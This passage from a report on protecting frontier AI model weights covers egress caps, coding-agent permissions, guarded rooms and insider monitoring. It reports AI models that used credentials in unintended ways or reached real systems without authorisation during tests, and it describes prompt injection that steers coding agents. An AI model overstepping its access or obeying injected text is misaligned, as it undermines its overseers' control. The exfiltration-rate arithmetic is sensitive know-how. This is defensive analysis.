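Google DeepMind also plans to have staff develop models through interfaces. Shah and colleagues want these interfaces to support standard machine-learning work, so that security engineers can concentrate on hardening them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest security level, applies the idea to a whole cluster. It places systems that need the weights inside a "weight enclave". Code can enter the enclave and the enclave can answer requests, but the weights cannot leave it over the network.

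Restricting remote users to an interface protects a model's files but does not prevent misuse of the model. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work and that the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

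### Capping outgoing data

If an intruder gets past all the earlier defenses, the remaining obstacle is the size of the files. The time needed to steal them is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave. A hypothetical model with 2 terabytes of weights contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| What the thief takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
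|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits each, 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| A quarter of the reduced weights, 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| An algorithmic insight, 50 kB | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

The cap has to sit where data leaves the cluster, since a thief need not route the files through the researcher's home.

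The table's middle rows show why a laboratory should not plan around the full 2 terabytes. If the laboratory stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief can round each one to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 500 gigabytes and leaves it working fairly well. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", only some of which handle any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises laboratories to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the full size.

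The laboratory needs a cap on total output as well as on each account, because an intruder can get around a per-account cap by using several accounts. Ten hijacked accounts sending 1 megabit per second each have the same effect as one sending 10. As an illustration, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights per year, which is 20 gigabytes for this model. It also suggests that each approved researcher might receive a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 times the limit. With that quota, an intruder with one account would need more than ten years to take the 125-gigabyte version, but one with all 50 would need ten weeks.

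A patient thief can also stay below the level that triggers an alarm. Sending 10 gigabytes a day takes just under 1 megabit per second, hardly noticeable on a large network, and transfers the 4-bit version in 50 days. The monitoring system has to add up what each account, job and destination has received over months, because no single day's traffic looks unusual.

A cap only delays a theft, so the right rate depends on how quickly the laboratory would notice one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a rate at which the weights can in principle be copied, for instance for backups, but so slowly that staff can detect and stop a theft. At LastPass, the security team learned of the alert 75 days after the intruder started copying the backups. To make copying the 125-gigabyte version take longer than that, a laboratory would need a total cap of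 about 150 kilobits per second, slower than many home connections were 20 years ago.

Delay also makes the stolen model less valuable to a competitor, since a frontier model can lose its lead within months. Delay helps less if the thief wants the model for building weapons, because an older model may be good enough.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both sides may be right about different systems. At SL4, RAND would limit the total data leaving the protected area each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, or 100 gigabytes for this model. A research cluster that sends back graphs and error messages could probably stay within that limit, but a data centre that serves a popular chatbot could not. At four bytes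 per token (the word fragments that models produce), 100 gigabytes is about 25 billion tokens, which a busy service could use up within a day. Customer traffic therefore needs a different safeguard, such as an interface that returns only text.

Sceptics also argue, with good reason, that the protection depends on models being large and does nothing for algorithmic insights. RAND concedes that the protection may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

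Laboratories sometimes have to move whole models, and those transfers look just like theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore requires staff to use encrypted physical media to move anything above the limit, so any large network transfer is suspicious. The standard acknowledges that this makes it harder to train a model across several sites, which involves constant traffic between them.

The cap on outgoing data also has to hold when someone makes a mistake or an intruder has administrator rights. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. A similar mistake could expose a cluster that holds model weights, though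 no weights were at stake in these incidents. At SL4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware, for example a cable that cannot carry more data than the cap allows, so that nobody can remove it from a hijacked session.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Anthropic limits outgoing data, but it is unclear how strict the limits are. In May 2025, it described these egress controls as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft of weights very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The work had already been useful because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

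By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called its bandwidth limits "preliminary" and said they made stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It has not published the rate, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the table applies. Anthropic also uses its cloud providers' own rules to stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Otherwise, a thief could copy the files to another account at the same cloud provider, which a bandwidth cap might miss.

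These details describe current practice and are not fixed commitments. Anthropic says it found the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its safety policy "overly rigid" and moved away from them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, deals with the ASL terms in an appendix. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does promise protections at least as rigorous as those of February 2026, and sets a target of July 2027 for a major hardening of internal systems. Anthropic published another risk report in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the details may also have changed since February.

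Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 controls to stop state hackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to systems that process weights. An outsider who hijacks such an insider's laptop may therefore be harder to stop than the attackers those controls are meant for.

Google DeepMind's published approach overlaps with Anthropic's. Shah and colleagues call for giving people the least access they need, only for as long as they need it, and for a team that reviews who has access. They put more emphasis than Anthropic does on interfaces that replace direct access, which are not among the ten controls Anthropic listed in February. Anthropic says much more about the controls it has already introduced. Neither company has published how many people can read its weights.

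### Coding agents with an employee's permissions

Researchers increasingly use coding agents in their remote sessions to edit files, run commands and fix errors. The easiest way to run an agent is under the researcher's own account. The agent can then open her files, read credentials saved by her command-line tools and submit jobs to the cluster, and the servers can't distinguish its requests from hers.

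An attacker can use a researcher's permissions without infecting the laptop. An AI agent reads web pages, error reports and other people's code, and any of these can contain text written to look like an instruction. If the agent follows it, the attacker's command runs with the researcher's permissions. According to a working draft by the security engineer ekr (2026), nobody knows how to completely secure an agent that receives input from third parties. The laboratory therefore has to limit the damage a misled agent can do.

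In February 2026, Anthropic's limits on its own AI agents still had gaps. Claude Code, its coding agent, usually needed permission to run commands that were not on the user's approved list, but Anthropic reported that most users automatically approved code changes and simple commands such as running tests. Some of its more autonomous agents ran in sandboxes, which limited their access to files and the network, but others did not. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 had, very rarely, used login credentials in ways the user did not intend, so an agent can misuse its access even when nobody has attacked it.

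Lists of approved commands provide less protection than they appear to. Permission to run tests is harmless if the tests can't be changed, but an agent that can edit the tests can put any command in one and run it.

It is safer to give the agent its own identity, with no permissions at the start, and let the researcher lend it what the task requires. To fix a fault in the code that loads training data, for example, the agent needs to read one repository, propose changes on a separate branch and run tests on a machine that holds no weights. A credential that allows only those actions and expires after two hours is enough. The agent doesn't need access to the researcher's email or her other repositories, or the right to start jobs on the main cluster.

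The agent does not need to hold even that credential. A separate program can keep it and make the permitted requests on the agent's behalf, so that a malicious web page cannot trick the agent into revealing it. The agent should run in a virtual machine without access to the researcher's home folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same strategy of restricting what an agent can do instead of relying only on supervision. It also reports that many of the most surprising security failures have occurred in this kind of containment.

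An agent that can read unpublished research code and reach a public code-sharing site can upload 50 kilobytes of that code in a moment, even if the site is on the approved list. Agents that work on sensitive code should have no route to any site that accepts uploads. If such an agent needs documentation from the web, a separate agent without access to the code can fetch it.

Only people should be able to give approvals. If agents can click "approve" in their users' browsers, they can complete a multi-party authorisation with no person involved. Requiring a touch on a physical security key prevents this. The same rules must cover agents that run on a supplier's servers. Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code through an employee's Codex account. A connection limited to one repository and one afternoon's task would probably have exposed less, or nothing.

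An agent's permissions also tend to grow. A researcher approves one more command or website because the agent is stuck, and nobody removes it. Code reviewers look at one change at a time and can miss the combined effect of many small ones. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined what frontier developers have published about their internal coding agents. They found descriptions of access controls, command lists and sandboxes, but no named owner of the policies behind them. The developers may well have such owners without saying so. A laboratory without an owner for these policies should appoint one, and should make every addition to an agent's permissions expire unless somebody renews it.

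## Allowing access to weights only on site

A laboratory can also block all remote access to the weights, so that anyone who needs the files has to work on site. This policy, a return-to-office requirement, and secrecy rules for meeting rooms each stop different attacks, although people often confuse the first with the other two.

Requiring staff to work in the office keeps laptops off home Wi-Fi and out of hotel rooms, and makes it harder for an impostor to hold a job under somebody else's name. But if the company's VPN still accepts outside logins, an intruder with stolen credentials can connect from another continent while the real employee is at her desk. The employer gains much more if it also closes remote access, because its servers can then reject every outside connection. Malware on a work laptop is about as dangerous in the office as outside it.

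A discussion rule limits where staff may talk about a project, and with whom. It protects algorithmic insights from eavesdroppers and from colleagues who do not need to know them. It does not protect files, so it achieves little if hundreds of people can open a code repository that contains the same insights.

Under an on-site access rule, staff can open the weights only from machines inside a guarded room. A thief with a copied session token, malware on a home laptop, and a misled coding agent all fail because they have no connection to the weights. The remaining risks are the people in the room, whatever they carry in or out, and copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Staff can still do their other work from home.

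RAND makes on-site access optional at SL3, where an isolated room is one of three approved ways to work with weights. SL4 allows remote requests if they pass through special-purpose hardware that can do little besides run or fine-tune the model. SL5 requires people who work with weights on an isolated network to be there in person, but it exempts the copies that serve customers.

### Inside the guarded room

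Governments have long used such rooms. In the United States, officials handle highly classified intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are covered by building rules known as ICD 705. RAND wants equivalent protection for weights at SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts the SCIF rules for AI laboratories. The two documents show roughly what a researcher would have to do to open a checkpoint.

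She first leaves her phone and laptop outside, because RAND bans digital devices in or near the protected area at SL4 and above. Guards and an electronic system both record her arrival. She then enters a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, where she must identify herself in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has followed her in.

The standard requires two authorised people in the room at all times, each with the highest of the laboratory's five internal clearances. Anyone else, including a repair technician, needs a constant escort.

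The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a well-equipped spy can pick up from outside. RAND is less demanding at SL4 and calls only for keeping screens out of sight of windows and equipment away from thin shared walls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against the interception of these radio signals.

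An employee working with the weights on site uses a computer connected by cable to a network with no path to the internet. At SL5, technicians have removed or disabled the computer's camera, speakers, Wi-Fi hardware and USB ports. Staff inspect every device, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden bugs.

RAND and the standard differ on what the researcher may do next. RAND's SL3 room lets her run any code and look at unlimited output, since nothing can leave electronically. The standard bans interactive coding next to the weights and requires every program to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs there. This gives better protection against a poisoned package brought in on a disc, but waiting for a signature on each change is impractical for a researcher who tries twenty small changes in an afternoon. The standard does let unreviewed experiments run elsewhere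 on the isolated network, on confined machines that can't read the weights. For exploratory work on the weights themselves, RAND's room is much more usable.

Taking results out is deliberately slow. At SL5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves, including paper. Files go onto encrypted media that are easy to destroy and can hold no more than 1% of the weights. For a model with 2 terabytes of weights, the limit is 20 gigabytes, so a DVD would qualify.

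RAND also caps the total at 50 gigabytes a month, which is generous for a model of this size because it allows 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the weights. By comparison, RAND's SL4 limit on network output is about 5%. A dishonest researcher could remove a usable 125-gigabyte portion in two and a half months if the reviewers approved every disc. The reviewers might well approve them, because nobody can tell by eye whether a large file of numbers contains measurements or disguised weights. A laboratory should scale the cap to its own model and prefer results that a reviewer can read, such as graphs and short tables.

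The room works because people can carry little data without a digital device. Even 125 gigabytes would fill more than 40 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, points out that people can memorise algorithms and ideas or pass them on in conversation, but can't do either with weights. The room therefore doesn't stop a researcher from leaving with the best idea she saw there. RAND adds that it may become harder over time to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

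The standard allows the room to be far from the data centre, for example in a San Francisco office, if the office meets the same building rules and connects through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. A room in an employee's home would not qualify. The standard leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

### Which jobs need the weights

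*SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) as work that requires direct access to weights. The list refers to access by computer systems. A training program needs the weights at every step, but the engineer watching it mostly needs a graph of the model's errors and a way to restart the run. RAND similarly says that most uses don't require flexible read access to the full weights.

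The table estimates what people in each job need. Laboratories divide the work differently, so the boundaries are approximate.

| Job | What staff usually need | When somebody has to enter the room |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining operations | Error graphs, hardware alarms, permission to pause or restart a run | To find a numerical fault inside a checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning | An interface that accepts training data and returns scores | To develop a method the interface doesn't support |
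| Interpretability | The model's internal signals, and sometimes the weights themselves | Often, for work on the largest models |
| Evaluation | Prompts and answers | For tests that alter the model or examine its internal signals |
| Product | Prompts and answers | Almost never |
| Serving software | A dummy model of the same shape | To check accuracy after compressing the real weights |

Software can do most of the weight handling during pretraining, which seems to be the job that most needs access. The Foundation for American Innovation describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for a long run and a portable copy of the model. An on-call engineer should be able to order a restart from yesterday's checkpoint without being able to open the file.

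Engineers who write the serving software can often use random numbers in place of the real weights. A model's speed depends mainly on how many weights it has and how they are arranged, so a dummy model with the same size and structure is good enough for much of their work at home. Work on compression is an exception because compression's effect on the model's answers depends on the real values.

Interpretability is the hardest work to move off site. RAND expects at least some of it to take place on an isolated network. Researchers can build their tools at home using small or public models and bring the finished tools on site, but this works badly if the behaviour they want to study appears only in the largest models.

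A laboratory should build good interfaces to its models before it ends remote access to the weights. Otherwise, much of its research staff would need secure workspaces on site, and managers would soon look for ways around the rule.

### Which break-ins it would have stopped

None of the break-ins described earlier is known to have exposed a frontier laboratory's weights. The right-hand column therefore describes a hypothetical case in which each organisation had kept the stolen secret, or the ability to change the system, inside a guarded room.

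| Break-in | Staff must work in the office | Access only from a guarded room |
|---|---|---|
| LastPass (home desktop) | Little effect if the vault still opens at home in the evening | Stops it, because the stolen password is useless outside |
| Disney | Little effect, since the malware was on a personal computer | Impractical for company chat |
| Okta | Little effect | Impractical for customer support |
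| CircleCI | Stops the copied cookie if servers also refuse outside connections | Probably stops it, if staff can reach production only from the room |
| Safe{Wallet} | Little effect on malware on the laptop | Probably stops it, if staff can change the live page only from the room |
| OpenAI (TanStack) | No effect | Protects code kept in the room |
| OpenAI (Hacktron) | No effect | Stops it, because Codex could not reach the code |
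| Change Healthcare | Stops it if the company closes its remote portal | Impractical for processing claims |
| North Korean laptop farms | Stops most of them | Stops the worker abroad from reaching the secret |
| Nghia Pho (NSA) | No effect | Works only with closed ports and searches at the exit |

Only the laptop farms and the breach through Change Healthcare's portal clearly depended on remote work. The two OpenAI break-ins did not require a remote worker. Requiring employees to work on site is therefore a weak defence against hackers unless the employer also shuts off remote access.

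Keeping a secret in a guarded room protects it much better, partly because taking it off the network defeats nearly every attack that arrives through the network. But a company can treat very few secrets this way. The weights of a model under development are a good candidate, since they are large and few people need to open them. Source code is harder to isolate because researchers edit it all day, and internal chat is nearly impossible to isolate.

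Pho is a warning against relying on the building, because he took secrets home from guarded premises for years.

### What laboratories do now

The best-known office restrictions at AI laboratories are mostly rules about what staff may discuss and limits on who may enter. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which restricts employees to projects they have clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who also had clearance, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks its being watched* (2025). Futurism reported that fingerprint readers controlled entry to some areas.

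The same Financial Times report described a technical measure that later accounts summarise differently. Dataconomy writes that OpenAI isolated proprietary technology on offline computers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a rule, meant to protect weights, that internal systems stay offline unless somebody approves an internet connection. If The Decoder is right, the strength of the rule depends on how many exceptions OpenAI has approved. Neither account mentions a rule that staff can open weights only from a guarded room.

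Constantin, citing a newer Financial Times report, writes that by November 2026 OpenAI's offices had "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures make it harder for a curious colleague or a visitor to overhear something. Neither company has said that its researchers must be in those buildings to access the weights.

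OpenAI's experience also shows how a rule limiting what employees discuss can fail. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, notes that the code's complexity may once have deterred attackers but that AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights. Both accounts can be true, since employees can avoid discussing a project and still leave traces of it in shared code.

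Anthropic told the Financial Times that it relies on strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Neither its published rules for weight access nor Google DeepMind's preference for restricted interfaces depends on where a researcher is.

Security staff from several laboratories have helped to plan stricter measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing, but says they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group behind the standard wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Laboratories would need to start early because builders can't quickly add shielded rooms to a finished office.

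Commercial pressure works against restricting weight access to on-site work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense, according to AsiaOne.

### How the rules fail

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors charged an employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the device was meant to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

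Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* that the accused is an engineer who joined in July 2025 and had no authority to enter that room. The complaint alleges that he used an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where to find executives. On 5 October he allegedly returned to look behind the television, and security staff found a similar recorder in his bag the same day. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

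If the allegations are true, working in the office gave him the opportunity. A rule about where staff may discuss sensitive work can even help a spy by showing where to listen. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was apparently installed, much sooner than the monthly sweeps that RAND suggests at SL3 would guarantee. The standard's ban on microphones and video-conferencing equipment in guarded rooms would make such a recorder easier to spot. An executive conference room needs that equipment for ordinary meetings, so conversations about unreleased techniques belong in a separate, nearly bare room.

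Attendance records can also be wrong, because a turnstile records which badge was scanned but not who scanned it. According to US prosecutors, another Google employee scanned the engineer Linwei Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China. A mantrap with a fingerprint check largely prevents this, though few companies would put one at the main entrance.

Emergencies make an on-site rule harder to keep. Suppose a training run on 50,000 chips stops at three in the morning, and the engineer who can fix the fault lives 40 minutes away. Under a two-person rule, a colleague has to come in as well. If each chip costs $2 an hour, every idle hour costs $100,000. The manager on duty will be tempted to open a remote connection for the night, and a temporary connection can easily outlast the emergency. Under RAND's SL5, nobody may break the security policy, even if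 the system stays down.

Responding quickly to a failed run on site is realistic only if somebody is already there. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on duty at all times takes at least nine employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Their salaries are small compared with the cost of idle chips. Software that automatically restarts a run from the last good checkpoint would handle many ordinary failures.

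The largest gap in on-site restrictions is that copies of the weights are also kept elsewhere. Once a laboratory releases a model, it needs copies in the data centres that serve customers, and a thief can target whichever copy is least protected. IAPS notes that weights can leave a data centre through its main network, through covert channels or through the management network, which administrators use to control and repair servers remotely. A laboratory that closes its researchers' remote sessions but doesn't secure the management network has left a remote route open. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a review of threats and gaps, was still an initial public draft in July.

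RAND suggested in 2024 that customer-facing copies should eventually sit inside tamper-proof hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. It knew of no product that did this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, argues that proven technology is already enough to build SL5 data centres for running trained models. These would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a popular chatbot because its developers change its software constantly.

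On-site access therefore makes most sense for models that a laboratory has not released. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly addresses the case of a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research, and whose best model would be worth more doing that research than answering customers. The laboratory can keep such a model on the isolated network, with no copies in outside data centres. If it later sells access to the model, the guarded room will protect only the copies that remain inside.

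## Monitoring staff, and what it does to their privacy

A guarded room protects the model weights, but most of a laboratory's staff never need to enter it. Their jobs require them to read code, design documents and chat messages on their laptops all day. If one of them decides to take some of this material, or an intruder takes over their account, the laboratory's remaining defence is to detect it. That requires records of what staff do, which for remote workers means monitoring them at home.

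### What each kind of monitoring records

The table runs roughly from the least intrusive kind of monitoring to the most intrusive.

| Kind of monitoring | What it records | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened which file, when and from where | Unexplained reading, usually afterwards | Anything nobody searches for |
| Security software on the device | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | Known malware, and programs that behave like it | New malware, as at CircleCI, and theft with ordinary tools |
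| Scanning of outgoing files | Names, labels, contents and destinations of uploads and attachments | A marked document on its way to a private account | Text that somebody has pasted, retyped or photographed |
| Anomaly detection | Departures from an account's usual behaviour | Sudden bulk copying, logins at odd hours | A slow thief, or an intruder who imitates the employee, as at LastPass |
| Screen or keystroke capture | Everything displayed or typed, including passwords and private messages | Copying by hand | A phone pointed at the screen |
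| Checks on personal accounts or finances | Debts, second jobs, public posts | Possible motives, undeclared businesses | A thief with tidy finances |

Software that scans outgoing files is usually called data loss prevention. It can look for a confidentiality label, search the text for project names, or compare the file with stored fingerprints of sensitive documents. Each method works only if the file still resembles the original.

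Anomaly detection starts from a baseline, such as the number of files an engineer normally opens in a week, and raises an alert when activity departs far enough from it. Research makes a poor baseline because somebody who joins a new project may open hundreds of unfamiliar files on the first day.

Screen and keystroke capture provides the fullest evidence but has the worst side effects. The recordings contain passwords, unpublished research and messages to spouses and doctors, so the laboratory has a second store of secrets to protect.

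Monitoring systems is different from monitoring people. A log on the weight storage records every request for the weights, whoever makes it, but nothing else that person does. A screen recorder on an employee's laptop captures everything she does on it, whether or not she goes near a secret. The storage log also works against an outsider who has hijacked her session, while a check on her finances does not. But a security team that uses the same access logs to rank employees by how suspicious they look is monitoring people.

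### Linwei Ding and the Apple Notes files

Google had most of the monitoring listed in the table when one of its engineers took more than a thousand confidential files. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes software that logged certain transfers out of the network, including uploads to personal cloud storage. Google also identified each device before letting it connect and required two-factor login. It compared door-badge records with the internet addresses of logins. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system was meant to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal".

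Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train its AI models. He copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work MacBook, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google account. He did this from 21 May 2022 until May 2023, and The Wire China reports that he uploaded 129 files on the first day. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

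A Google security manager testified at the trial that the cutting and pasting had removed information identifying the material as Google's (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). A scanner looking for that information could not have distinguished the material from an employee's notes.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some contained information about employees, which made Google suspect that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, at one in the morning Chinese time, and noticed that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. He signed a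 statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

By then Ding had more than 14,000 pages in his personal account and was running his own AI company in China. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement.

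On 29 December Google learned from a tip that he had presented himself as the company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Its investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage also showed that a colleague had scanned his badge on three days in early December while he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of his former interns.

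The badge scans should have made Ding easier to catch, because the location signal was supposed to detect mismatches like a badge scan in California and a login from China. The indictment does not say whether the signal went off, or whether Ding had disguised where he was connecting from.

Google therefore already had the records that revealed the theft, but nobody had searched them for 19 months. Searching Ding's past uploads before closing the first case would have helped more than recording more activity. Google could also have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, which requires no judgement about anyone's character. Ding might then have photographed his screen, but he would have needed a very large number of photographs to copy 14,000 pages.

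Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. They had an interest in saying so, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But according to the indictment, Google gave access to the alleged trade secrets only to staff who needed them for their jobs.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution,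 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He was appealing in October, when the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more careful thief would presumably have gone undetected for longer, so that description is not reassuring for other employers.

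### Why most alarms are false

Most people who set off an alarm like Ding's are innocent, which partly excuses the investigator who closed his case. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, one of whom steals something each year. Its monitoring has a 90% chance of catching the thief, and each innocent employee has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. These numbers are invented, and the detection rate is probably too high.

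If each of 2,000 employees has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm each month, the laboratory can expect 240 false alarms a year. With one thief on the staff and a 90% chance of catching them, it can expect 0.9 real catches in the same year, or about 267 false alarms per catch. If an alarm takes a day to investigate, the false alarms occupy one person for the whole working year. An innocent employee has an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in a year, and a 38% chance over four years.

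Now suppose that the laboratory monitors only the 40 people who can open the weights.

| Who is monitored | False alarms a year | Expected catches a year | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 staff | 240 | 0.9 | 267 |
| 40 people with weight access, if the thief is one of them | 4.8 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 40 people with weight access, if the thief could equally be anyone on the staff | 4.8 | 0.018 | 267 |

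Monitoring fewer people always reduces the number of false alarms, but it makes each alarm more likely to be real only if thieves are concentrated in the monitored group. That is a reasonable assumption for model weights, because an employee needs access to the files to steal them. With about five false alarms a year, the laboratory can investigate each one properly without monitoring the other 1,960 people.

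The same approach would have missed Ding, who had no weights to steal. Too many people need to know a laboratory's algorithmic insights for it to protect them by monitoring only a small group. It can instead require two warning signs before opening an investigation. If the second sign appears for 90% of thieves but only 5% of false alarms, 240 false alarms fall to 12, while expected catches fall only from 0.9 to 0.81. That leaves about 15 false alarms per catch. The calculation assumes that innocent people rarely show both signs for the same reason, which is not always true. For example, an engineer visiting family abroad might back up an unusual amount of data before she leaves and then log in from an unusual place.

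Nationality is a bad second sign. Using it would cast suspicion on many honest people, including many of the laboratory's best researchers, and treating staff differently because of their nationality is generally illegal. The Wire China describes the US government's China Initiative, which included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin before the government ended it in 2022.

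### Insider-risk programmes at the laboratories

Laboratories have begun to hire professionals for this work. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and that in August 2025 OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to run corporate security. People with that background know how foreign services recruit employees, which matters because an employee under pressure may behave normally until the theft. They also come from agencies whose staff accept far more intrusion than software engineers expect.

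Outsiders know very little about what these programmes do. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that laboratories tell regulators how they vet people for high-risk jobs, how many staff have each kind of access, whether they log and analyse the use of internal models, and how many people they have flagged. Delaney and colleagues would put this information in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

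Their caution about disclosure is sensible for detection rules but less convincing for totals. If a laboratory reported that it investigated 30 people last year and cleared 29, a thief would learn little, but other staff would learn how likely they are to be investigated and how investigations usually end.

Delaney and colleagues also warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. An insider-risk programme is therefore a poor substitute for limits on who can access the weights and how much data can leave.

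### What the law allows in 2026

The rules on monitoring depend mainly on where the employee works, so a laboratory with offices in San Francisco, London and Paris has to follow three sets. All three generally permit security monitoring of work systems if the employer tells staff about it and collects no more than the purpose requires.

In California, the state's consumer privacy act has fully covered employees of large companies since January 2023. An employer must tell staff what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it, at or before the time of collection. The collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a written risk assessment before an employer uses automated processing to infer things like reliability or behaviour from systematic observation of its staff, which includes much anomaly detection.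 For monitoring that began before 2026, employers have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

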